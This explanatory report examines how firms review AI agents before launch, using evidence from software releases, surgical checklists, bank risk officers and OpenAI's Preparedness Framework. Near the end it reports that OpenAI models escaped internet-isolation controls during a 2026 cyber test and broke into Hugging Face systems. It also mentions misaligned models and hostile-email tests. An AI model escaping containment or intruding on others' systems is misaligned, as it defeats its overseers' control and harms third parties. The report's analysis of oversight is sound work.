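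The survey cannot show whether the boards came before the failures, because everyone answered at a single point in time. The failures quite likely came first, since DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, and Amazon's sign-off rule is a recent example. A firm with brittle old software would then have both a board and a high failure rate, even if the board did some good. The survey also relied on the same person to report both the process and the results. DORA recruited through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, which probably brought in people who already favoured fast, frequent releases.

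The measure of failure matters even more for AI review. DORA counted changes that degraded a service and needed a quick repair. When an invoice agent pays a fraudster, the service has not degraded, and the customer may find out weeks later. The survey is decent evidence against using a distant committee to catch ordinary bugs, but it provides little evidence about whether a fraud specialist should look at an agent's permissions.

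DORA recommends that a teammate, not the author, approve each change and that automatic limits block dangerous ones. It wants boards to concentrate on improving the process and on large trade-offs, such as speed against business risk. For the invoice agent, a colleague could approve a new way of reading dates, while a higher payment cap would still go to someone outside the team. The colleague would know the software much better than a board member, but she would also be working to the same launch date as the author.

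Firms can also make the approval process clearer without changing who approves what. Survey respondents who clearly understood the process, including the steps from submission to acceptance, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. The same doubts about cause apply. Still, a product manager who knows that a review takes eight days can plan for it.

### Two results from one surgical checklist

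Surgeons have tested a compulsory pause on far more cases than any technology firm has. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the operation, discusses how much blood the patient may lose, and its members introduce themselves by name and role. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, in eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

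Hospitals around the world adopted the surgical safety checklist, and Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be chance, and the complication rate barely moved, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Yet nearly all the large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations.

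One explanation is that the Ontario hospitals were not actually using the checklist. Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop it, pointed out that British hospitals had also reported near-universal adoption, yet observers there saw staff follow the critical elements in only 9% of cases. Another surgeon, Lucian Leape, had similar doubts about Ontario, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations, and deaths fell only among those patients. This supports the explanation, but teams may skip the checklist when a patient is already in trouble, which would make the skipped cases look worse even if the checklist had no effect.

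Hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. Each of Haynes's hospitals had a local project leader, its administrators' backing and information about its own weak points, and staff adapted the checklist to the way they worked. Gawande says that Ontario's programme was weak and involved no team training. He seems to overstate this, because 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach's team that they had used some special intervention or educational programme, although nobody measured how good these were.

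Gawande also objects that the Ontario study was too small and too short. Urbach and colleagues had argued in the paper that more than 200,000 procedures were plenty. The study was large enough to rule out the halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues found, but too small to rule out a modest benefit, since its margin of error runs from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more. If the 9% fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. In a programme at American veterans' hospitals that Gawande cites, deaths took three months to begin falling, and the Ontario study covered only the period from three to six months after each hospital started.

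The first study may have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Most of the fall in deaths came from hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate dropped from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the hospitals in richer countries, one of which was in Toronto, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either. Later research has not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery.

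Probably all of these explanations are partly true. Haynes and colleagues, unlike the Ontario hospitals, recorded whether teams carried out six basic safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. A technology firm could usefully do the same by counting how many agents launched with permissions they didn't need, before and after it introduced a review. If that number doesn't fall, a 100% completion rate for the forms is not evidence that the review made agents safer.

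### What happens when reviewers are nearly full

A review can be well designed and still cause long delays if too many products arrive. The standard formula for a simple queue is

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where W is the average time from submission to decision, including the review itself. Say a team of reviewers can complete 10 reviews a week.

| Products arriving per week | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or in review |
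|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

Increasing arrivals by about a quarter, from 8 to 9.9, makes the wait 20 times longer. Products arrive unevenly, and some reviews take much longer than others. A team with spare time can catch up after a bad week, but the backlog stays if the team is always busy. At 9.5 arrivals, the review itself takes half a working day on average, and the product spends the other 95% of its two weeks waiting.

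The formula assumes that products arrive at random, that review times vary a lot and that the reviewers work like a single server. If every review took exactly the same time, the two-week figure would fall to about one week. At 9.9 arrivals, the queue would need decades to settle at its ten-week average, and people in the firm would notice a backlog that mostly grows but occasionally shrinks. Firms also rush urgent launches through review, which delays the others.

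If coding agents let product teams build a quarter faster, the 8 products arriving for review each week become 10, and the queue keeps growing for as long as that pace lasts instead of settling around an average. At 12 a week, the backlog grows by two every week. After a year it holds about 100 products, and a new one waits ten weeks. This happens even though nobody is trying to obstruct the products and each reviewer is working as hard as before.

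A firm that acts early can keep waits short without doubling its reviewers. If arrivals doubled to 16 a week, a capacity of 18 would keep the average wait at half a week. The firm could also send fewer products to reviewers, which is the purpose of the kind of automated triage Meta has tried, or make each review shorter. With 9.5 arrivals a week, removing enough duplicated questions to raise capacity from 10 reviews to 11 cuts the wait from two weeks to about five days. A new form that lowers capacity to 9.6 raises the wait to ten weeks, but the person who adds it will see only the few extra minutes it takes a reviewer.

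At 8 arrivals the reviewers are idle a fifth of the time, and this spare capacity keeps the queue short. A manager who looks at how busy people are will mistake it for waste.

Long queues also make reviews worse. A reviewer with 99 products waiting has a strong incentive to skim, so a team may wait ten weeks for a ten-minute review that delays its agent without making it safer.

### Do teams go round a slow review?

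Many people in technology firms would say that slow reviews lead teams to skip them, and it would be surprising if that never happened. But the independent evidence is thin. The closest is DORA's finding on large batches, which concerns teams that still go through approval and adapt to it by submitting less often. British surgical teams skipped most of a safety checklist that their hospitals reported using, but they may have thought it pointless or felt awkward doing it, and nobody has shown that they were short of time.

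Dekker and Pitzer cite figures for Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82). People may have been keeping quiet about problems. Similarly, once product managers learn that ticking "can act without asking" on an intake form adds six weeks to the review, some will describe their agent as an assistant that makes suggestions. A firm could test for this by comparing a sample of forms with what the agents can do. A rise in low-risk declarations just after the queue lengthens would also be a warning sign.

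### What a delay can buy

A good argument for friction is that someone can only stop a bad launch if there is time between the decision and the launch. Engineers had a few hours to object on the evening before the *Challenger* launch. With a few more days, someone might have thought to chart the flights without O-ring damage too. Even Dekker (2014), a strong critic of safety bureaucracy, accepts in an article for safety practitioners that front-line experts get things wrong and can mistake past success for safety. A team that has built an agent and watched it work for months is at risk of the same mistake.

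Time also produces evidence if the agent is in use. Suppose the invoice agent sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, and a pilot group of customers makes 200 payments a week. The chance that at least one payment has gone to the wrong account is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, after one week and 55% after four. The three extra weeks of piloting triple the chance of finding the fault while exposing only a few customers to it. If the agent's form instead sat in a reviewer's inbox for those three weeks, the chance would stay at 18%.

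The surgical checklist adds little delay because its pause comes just before the first cut, when everyone who could object is in the room. Most product reviews cannot be that short, but the cost of waiting should still be weighed along with the risk. In the earlier example, each week of delay cost the company $40,000, the approved-supplier list took four weeks to build, and the cautious reviewer valued it at $320,000. A two-week queue before the work can start brings the total cost to $240,000, so the list is still worth building. A ten-week queue brings it to $560,000, which is more than the reviewer's own estimate of the list's value, although the list was worth building when she proposed it.

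A firm can find out how much of its review time is spent waiting by logging what happens each day. The log should show whether a reviewer was reading, a tester was attacking the agent, a pilot was running, or nothing was happening. If an agent spent 40 days in review and work happened on only six of them, the firm could probably cut most of the other 34 without making customers less safe.

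## Why do some reviewers change decisions while others are ignored?

A quick review is useless if the product team can ignore the reviewer. Researchers have measured reviewers' influence best in banks, where traders and executives earn bonuses by taking risks and a separate staff tries to restrain them. American banks disclose who their senior risk officers are, and share prices and loan records show how the banks fared. Technology firms publish very little of this kind about their reviewers. A bank's risk officer watches a whole portfolio, whereas an AI reviewer usually examines one product, but both have to restrain people who gain from going ahead.

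### Rank and pay

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) used annual filings to score the strength of risk management at 72 American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) for each year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the assets in the American banking system at the end of 2007. The score combines six measures. Four are whether the company had a chief risk officer (the person responsible for risk across the whole company), whether that officer held executive rank, whether the officer was among the company's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average committee.

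Most companies had a chief risk officer or an equivalent but gave the post little standing. The post existed in 80.6% of the yearly observations, but the officer was an executive in only 40.2% of all observations and among the five best-paid people in 20.5%. In 69.3% of the observations, no independent director on the risk committee had any experience in the financial industry.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared these scores with each company's tail risk, meaning the size of its rare, large losses. They measured it as the average fall in the company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which came to 4.7%. A company that scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a company and the average) had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, which would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to about 4.4%. When they compared each company with itself over time,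 the same difference in score went with 13.2% lower tail risk, which would reduce the fall to about 4.1%. These reductions are modest but worth a lot of money to a large bank.

Companies that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and smaller losses on their worst days during the financial crisis of the next two years. They seemed to have bought fewer of the riskier mortgage securities too, but this result disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more carefully for company size.

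It is harder to tell whether the risk officers caused any of this. A cautious company may both hire a strong risk officer and invest cautiously, in which case the officer is only a sign of the caution. Some evidence fits this explanation. The companies that suffered most in Russia's 1998 financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than others in the following years, as they would have if they had learned from their losses. Comparing each company with itself over time controls for permanent differences in culture, but not for a change in attitude that leads a company to promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes cannot explain the whole result, but they admit that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

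### More derivatives after the appointment

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. They studied how the 157 largest American banks used derivatives between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, which are credit derivatives and privately agreed options and swaps, but no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. Growth in trading alone probably doesn't explain this difference, because a bank that was simply trading more would have bought more of every kind.

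The three sociologists offer two explanations. One is how risk officers understood their job. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell works, risk managers became important during the turbulent 1980s and lost power in the booming 1990s. They regained it by telling bank leaders that risk managers could raise profits as well as limit losses. Their stated aim became maximising risk-adjusted returns, or earning as much as possible for the amount of risk taken. A risk officer with that aim sees an unused allowance for risk as a missed chance to profit, and a complex derivative as a precise way to use up that allowance.

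The other explanation is what Dobbin and his colleagues call "organizational licensing". Psychologists have found that people who have just done something good sometimes feel freer to behave badly. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest that something similar can happen in a bank, where the managers of trading desks policed their own risks less once the bank had appointed a senior person to look after risk. The same could happen in a technology firm whose engineers know that a security reviewer will examine their agent later.

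A bank's holdings cannot show what its trading managers were thinking, so both explanations are inferences. The order of events is also uncertain, because a bank that planned to expand into complicated derivatives had a good reason to promote a risk expert first. Ellul and Yerramilli's data give this some support, since companies with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk management a year later.

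### Appointments required by law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a cleaner test possible. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Some banks already complied, while others had to create the committee or the post. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare how risk changed in the two groups. It also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with similar banks just below it.

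Neither comparison showed that a risk committee reduced risk. Chief risk officers were not shown to reduce it either, and there was weak evidence that they increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but it fell no more at the banks that had to make appointments than at the banks that had already made them.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises the researchers' later analysis, which extended the data to 2018. They ran the analysis 120 ways, with five measures of risk. Having a risk committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of these versions, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in the rest. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, close to the 3% found for lower risk. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance,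 although the versions use the same banks and so are not 120 independent tests. Too few banks were near the $50 billion line to repeat that comparison for risk officers.

| Study | Banks and years | What differed between banks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72, 1995–2010 | Rank and pay of the risk officer, and the activity and experience of the board's committee | 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk for each standard deviation of strength |
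| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | 157, 1995–2010 | Whether the bank had a chief risk officer | More of the riskiest derivatives, no more of the traditional ones |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94, 2005–2015 | Whether the law forced the bank to create the committee or post | No reduction in risk |

Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers counted. Ellul and Yerramilli counted any chief credit or compliance officer with company-wide responsibility as a risk officer, so by 2008 every company in their sample had one. In the 157-bank sample, nearly 27% had one that year. Ellul and Yerramilli's later results therefore compare strong risk officers with weak ones, while the other two studies compare banks that have the title with banks that don't. Balasubramanyan and colleagues think the findings fit together, because other aspects of risk management may matter more than the post. They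 also cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference.

If risk officers were given titles without authority, that would explain why the legal requirement did so little. *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (Bank Director, 2012) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. One loss is weak evidence, since even a good risk officer cannot prevent every loss. But the European code of practice for AI asks large developers to put an executive in charge of monitoring risk, and that executive could easily have a title without authority too.

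However, authority does not explain the derivatives trading. Pernell told the University of Toronto that banks had made their risk experts executives and given them "a lot more power". If she is right, these officers had influence and used it to encourage trading. The most plausible reading of the three studies is that rank makes people listen to a reviewer, but what happens next depends on what she is trying to achieve. If a firm promotes its head of AI review to the executive team and then pays her for launches, the promotion could increase risk.

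Risk can also rise for a good reason. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) offer a theory of why a bank's risk committee can be valuable to shareholders even when it does not reduce the bank's risk. Better controls may let a bank sensibly take on business it would otherwise have refused. Similarly, an executive might never have given the invoice agent access to a bank account if a reviewer had not insisted on the $1,000 cap. The firm carries more risk than if it had launched nothing, but the review was still effective because the agent is much safer than one with the bookkeeper's full permissions.

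### Making tools that managers use

Most reviewers cannot raise their own rank, so they have to win influence in other ways. In a 2015 field study of two large British banks, Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo asked why risk managers with similar formal positions came to have very different amounts of influence. At one bank, risk managers took part in important decisions across the business, while at the other, few people outside their own specialism paid them much attention. Hall and his colleagues attribute much of the difference to toolmaking. The influential risk managers kept building and adapting tools, such as models and reports, that let other managers use their expertise, and they involved those managers in the work.

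This idea is useful because it treats influence as a competition. A bank executive hears from accountants, lawyers, strategists and traders, and has time for only some of them. An expert who relies on being in the room loses influence when someone else is invited instead. If the expert has made a good tool, managers can keep using it after the expert has left and bring the results to meetings themselves.

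The forty-question form helps only the reviewer, but a reviewer of the invoice agent could fairly easily make a tool that also helps the engineers. Suppose she writes a short program that lists the agent's permissions and everything it did last month, and the list shows that the agent used only six of its 40 permissions. Engineers have their own reasons to want this list, since unused permissions make faults harder to trace, and removing the other 34 takes an afternoon. A set of hostile emails that runs against every new version of the agent could become just as popular, because it would show engineers within minutes whether yesterday's change had broken something.

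The study followed only two banks, and influence there could have come from differences the researchers did not notice, such as a chief executive who liked risk models. It also explains how risk managers became influential, not whether their banks became safer, and the derivatives study suggests why that difference matters. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes discusses whether chief risk officers are "compliance champions" or "business partners" and distinguishes two ambitious versions of the job. A strategic controller builds risk into the figures by which the bank judges its businesses. A strategic adviser brings experience to senior managers' decisions and questions their assumptions.

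A strategic controller's figures can be extremely popular with traders, who get permission to trade when the figures show an acceptable risk. The hostile-email test has the same weakness. Once the team has a score, a product manager will ask what score is good enough to remove the user's confirmation step, and may use the reviewer's test to argue for a riskier agent. That argument can be fair, but the reviewer still has to be willing to say that the score does not settle the question, so she also needs to be an adviser.

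### Working with the people under review

Safety officers in laboratories have a different problem from bank risk managers, because scientists do not much want their tools. Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, report on six years of fieldwork during the creation of an environment, health and safety management system. Under such a system, the organisation takes over part of the regulator's work by setting its own standards and seeing that people meet them. Huising and Silbey found that the gap between the rules and daily practice, which the system should close, kept coming back because practical work constantly produces situations that nobody anticipated when writing the system.

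The front-line managers who coped best kept activities within an acceptable range of variation, close to what the regulations specified, rather than trying to eliminate the gap between regulations and practice. Huising and Silbey call this relational regulation and identify four practices in it: "narrating the gap, inquiring without constraint, integrating pluralistic accounts, and crafting pragmatic accommodations".

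Suppose a firm's policy requires a person to approve every payment its AI agent makes, and a reviewer hears that customers' bookkeepers are clicking through sixty approvals each morning without reading them. She could report a breach, or she could say openly that the practice has departed from the policy and ask what might explain it, including matters outside security, such as when suppliers expect their money. The engineers, the support staff and a bookkeeper will each tell her something different, and she has to fit their accounts together. They might agree that the agent can pay small, regular bills to known suppliers without asking, and that a person must check the four or five others properly. This would break the letter of the policy but protect customers better than unread approvals do.

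Meyer and Rowan noticed the same sort of behind-the-scenes repair in 1977, but treated it mainly as what keeps a decoupled organisation running. Huising and Silbey see it as how compliance happens. They conclude that people's grasp of how they depend on one another, "rather than the management system per se", assures compliance. The journal that published their article gave it a prize and praised its account of the coordinators' "halting, uncertain problem-solving work", according to MIT News' *Anthropologist Silbey receives award for research on forging safety in science labs*.

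Huising's later study, *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), compares two groups of safety specialists who had formal authority over the same kind of laboratory scientists. One group did its own menial work in the laboratories, such as routine checks, while the other delegated it. Scientists complied more readily with the first group, because the chores gave those specialists regular contact with the scientists and knowledge of what went on. Engineers would probably also comply more readily with a security reviewer who works with them to correct an agent's permissions than with one who sends them a ticket.

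Fieldwork in laboratories can show how this kind of influence works but not how often it succeeds. Such influence also takes time to build, and a reviewer with eleven launches in a week will not have time to visit bookkeepers. Accommodations are risky because each can become the precedent for the next, as NASA's acceptance of damaged O-rings did before *Challenger*. A reviewer who lets the agent pay small bills without asking should therefore write down what counts as small.

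### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Early studies of AI ethics staff describe people who had to rely on relationships and persuasion because they had little rank and few tools. These studies date from before firms were selling agents, when many of these jobs were new.

*Owning Ethics* (Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, 2019) studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for dealing with ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies. Their main obstacle was their companies' outlook. Colleagues assumed that talented engineers could judge ethical questions for themselves, expected every problem to have a technical fix, and accepted only as much ethics as the market would reward. Ethics owners had to work within these assumptions to get anything done. Colleagues welcomed proposals for a checklist or a software tool, but it was much harder to suggest that the company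 should not build something.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people in industry whose work included concrete projects on responsible or fair AI. Their most common problems were decision-makers whom nobody held accountable, poorly informed performance trade-offs and misaligned incentives. Their companies tended to act only under outside pressure. Rakova and colleagues describe how hard this is for staff, who are supposed to change the organisation but also have careers in it, and may not be rewarded for changing it. The paper borrows the term "tempered radicals" for employees who keep pushing a company to change through small, persistent steps.

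Researchers can put outside pressure on companies. In the *Gender Shades* project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested several companies' facial recognition products and published the results along with the companies' reactions. Audits like this can help staff inside a company get a product changed. Law can also help reviewers, and a vague law may help more than a precise one. Rakova and colleagues cite Bamberger and Mulligan's research on privacy, which found that ambiguous requirements made companies rely on their privacy professionals' judgement, and so gave those professionals autonomy and power. Edelman found that ambiguity in employment law let companies' own staff decide what compliance meant, often to the companies' advantage. Both can be true, since a vague law can give specialists power without specifying how they should use it.

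In the third study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues talked to technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development, and found three barriers. The workers could not get ethics made a priority in companies that organised everything around launches. They could not easily measure ethics, and their companies rewarded people for improving metrics. Finally, the companies kept reorganising their teams, which cut the workers off from the knowledge and relationships they depended on.

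Frequent reorganisation seriously weakens relational influence. A reviewer may spend a year getting to know the six people who build the invoice agent and then find that four of them have moved. Her formal authority and tools would have survived the move. A company that relies on goodwill between its reviewers and engineers can therefore lose much of its review by reorganising, without anybody intending to weaken it.

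Ali and colleagues also found that workers took on great personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. The risk falls on the individual because she has no rule to support her. If company policy bars agents from launching without a payment cap, a reviewer who points out that the cap is missing is doing her job. Without that policy, she is trying to delay her colleagues' launch over something that may never happen. The product manager who ignores her runs much less risk, because even if fraud follows, many people will have approved the launch. Some reviewers leave instead, as some of OpenAI's safety staff have.

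Attendees at a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues recommended giving people at every level a veto. This appeals to people who take a risk by objecting, because the risk would fall on their role rather than on them personally. But a veto also makes obstruction possible, and a reviewer who fears blame may use it too often.

These interviews, too, give only the reviewers' side. Some of the concerns that product teams ignored were probably wrong, but nobody checked, and there is no measure like the bank's share price to test them against.

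Later studies find much the same problem. The staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed still lacked authority over products, and the data scientists in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* did not think that the governance team's work concerned them. Access seems to be the main change. A firm like Microsoft, which conducts thousands of reviews a year, routinely sends products to its reviewers, so they no longer have to persuade teams to include them. Access does not ensure influence, however, and newer proposals try to build influence in the ways that worked in the British bank and the laboratories. The workshops in *Engaged AI Governance*, for example, would give the reviewer both a working relationship and a tool.

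### Capture

A reviewer who depends on a product team for information and for invitations to early meetings, where she does the most good, has a reason to keep the team happy. She also eats lunch with its members and understands how hard they have worked. After a year or two, she may judge the agent's risks much as they do, without any bribery or bad faith. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and the same thing can happen inside a firm.

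Reviewers can become useful to the business by taking on its aims. The clearest example may be the risk managers in Pernell, Jung and Dobbin's account, although this happened to a profession and not to one person. They lost influence while they presented themselves as preventing losses, and regained it by promising to help the business make money. By the time banks made them executives, they favoured the products they might once have questioned. Something similar happened to the privacy specialists Waldman studied, who worked hard for privacy as their companies defined it.

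Capture is hard to detect because skilled reviewers also hold back some concerns. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 problems with the invoice agent. If she raises them all, the tired product team may fix the four easiest, which are mostly about wording. If she raises only the five worst, the team might fix four, including the missing payment cap. A colleague who has worked with the team for two years might also raise five problems and get four fixed, but leave out the cap because he knows that it would delay the launch and that the product manager is under pressure. Both reviews would be recorded as five concerns raised and four resolved.

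To tell whether a reviewer influences a team or has been captured by it, a firm could occasionally give the same agent to a second reviewer who does not know the team, and compare their lists of concerns. Differences would not prove capture, because the regular reviewer knows the product better and may have good reasons for dropping a concern. But if the concerns he drops are regularly the ones that would have moved a launch date, the firm has a problem. The firm could also check whether a reviewer has ever held up a launch. A reviewer who has not done so in three years may have excellent relations with teams that fix everything early, but the firm should then be able to point to those fixes.

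Moving reviewers around before they get too close to a team destroys the relationships that made them effective, just as reorganisations did for the workers Ali and colleagues interviewed. Splitting the job between two people is probably better. One reviewer works with the team from the start, helps design the payment cap and learns what worries the engineers. A second reviewer, who isn't close to the team, reads the first reviewer's list of dropped concerns and gives the sign-off. The second reviewer knows less about the agent and will sometimes ask for something pointless, so the firm should save this arrangement for agents that can do serious damage.

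Who decides the reviewer's pay also matters. Many firms ask colleagues for their opinions at appraisal time, and a product manager is entitled to report that a reviewer was slow or got the facts wrong. But if the product manager's satisfaction directly affects the reviewer's bonus, a reviewer who insists on a four-week delay risks a smaller bonus. The firm can avoid this by having the head of security or risk decide the bonus, as long as that person's own bonus does not depend on the launch.

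## What does an agent go through before a frontier AI company releases it?

The bank risk managers and laboratory safety officers in those studies owed much of their influence to custom and personal skill. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, have put more of their review process in writing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has stated publicly who assesses a new model, who decides whether to release it and who can reverse that decision.

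OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the gravest dangers, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach that would build on the Preparedness Framework. It was still using that framework's thresholds in September, when it classified a new model called Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out how the company controls a model from training to public release.

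### Which dangers count

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target is High. One that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help is Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development.

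The invoice agent would fall far short of these thresholds by paying fraudsters. Even if 10,000 customers each lost $300,000, the total would be $3 billion, far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI set the bar high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and it handles lesser harms by other means. But a customer who reads that a model has been through the Preparedness process learns almost nothing about whether it will pay a false invoice.

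OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers large-scale manipulation of people and loss of human control over a model, though OpenAI calls most of its work on measuring these two risks exploratory.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only the company's staff use them. OpenAI may also review an existing model again after adding a significant new feature, if the earlier assessment no longer fits. Permissions added after launch could lead to such a review, but only if they could plausibly take the system over a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. New access to a customer's bank account would probably not be enough.

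### From test scores to a decision

A review under the Preparedness Framework begins with automated tests. Staff run them on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. For each test, the company sets in advance the score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users often get more out of a model after release than its developers did before.

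The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for closer study, such as laboratory work or tests by outside experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm in the proposed release, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. It covers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. For example, it might cite monitoring as a way to catch a malicious user and restricted permissions as a way to stop a misaligned model.

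SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group advises leadership on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

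Under the framework, SAG also cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without its participation. There is a good case for this rule, because it prevents SAG from blocking a decision by never finishing its work and leaves responsibility with the people who own the decision, as the three lines model recommends.

The argument against this arrangement is that SAG has little bargaining power. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and controls the money for safeguards. If SAG needs three more weeks and leadership wants to launch on Tuesday, the rules favour leadership. The board can reverse the decision, but only if its members hear about the disagreement in time, and they depend largely on leadership for information. Employees provide another check, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation and can report suspected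 breaches. Whether OpenAI has followed these rules when it was in a hurry is a separate question.

OpenAI's practice on doubtful cases is more encouraging. According to its Frontier Governance Framework, the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported such a case on August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. On September 1, after more tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification, the company's first at that level. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, the engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous.

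Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The rule is less strict than it looks because OpenAI writes that standard itself and so controls what would end the halt. OpenAI could hardly have written a detailed standard years before any such model existed, but this means its staff would be drafting the standard while a model's development is on hold.

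Competition can also lower the requirements. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The argument for the clause is that withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. The danger is that each exception becomes the starting point for the next decision, as Vaughan found at NASA. The public announcement would at least let outsiders see that the standard had changed.

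### Reviews before staff use and before release

A review just before public release would have missed the incident that most changed OpenAI's procedure. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible.

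OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by its own staff) and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI can stop training or decide against release. SAG may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them.

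| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | The model's own training, filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | The model's own training, filters, investigation of misuse afterwards |

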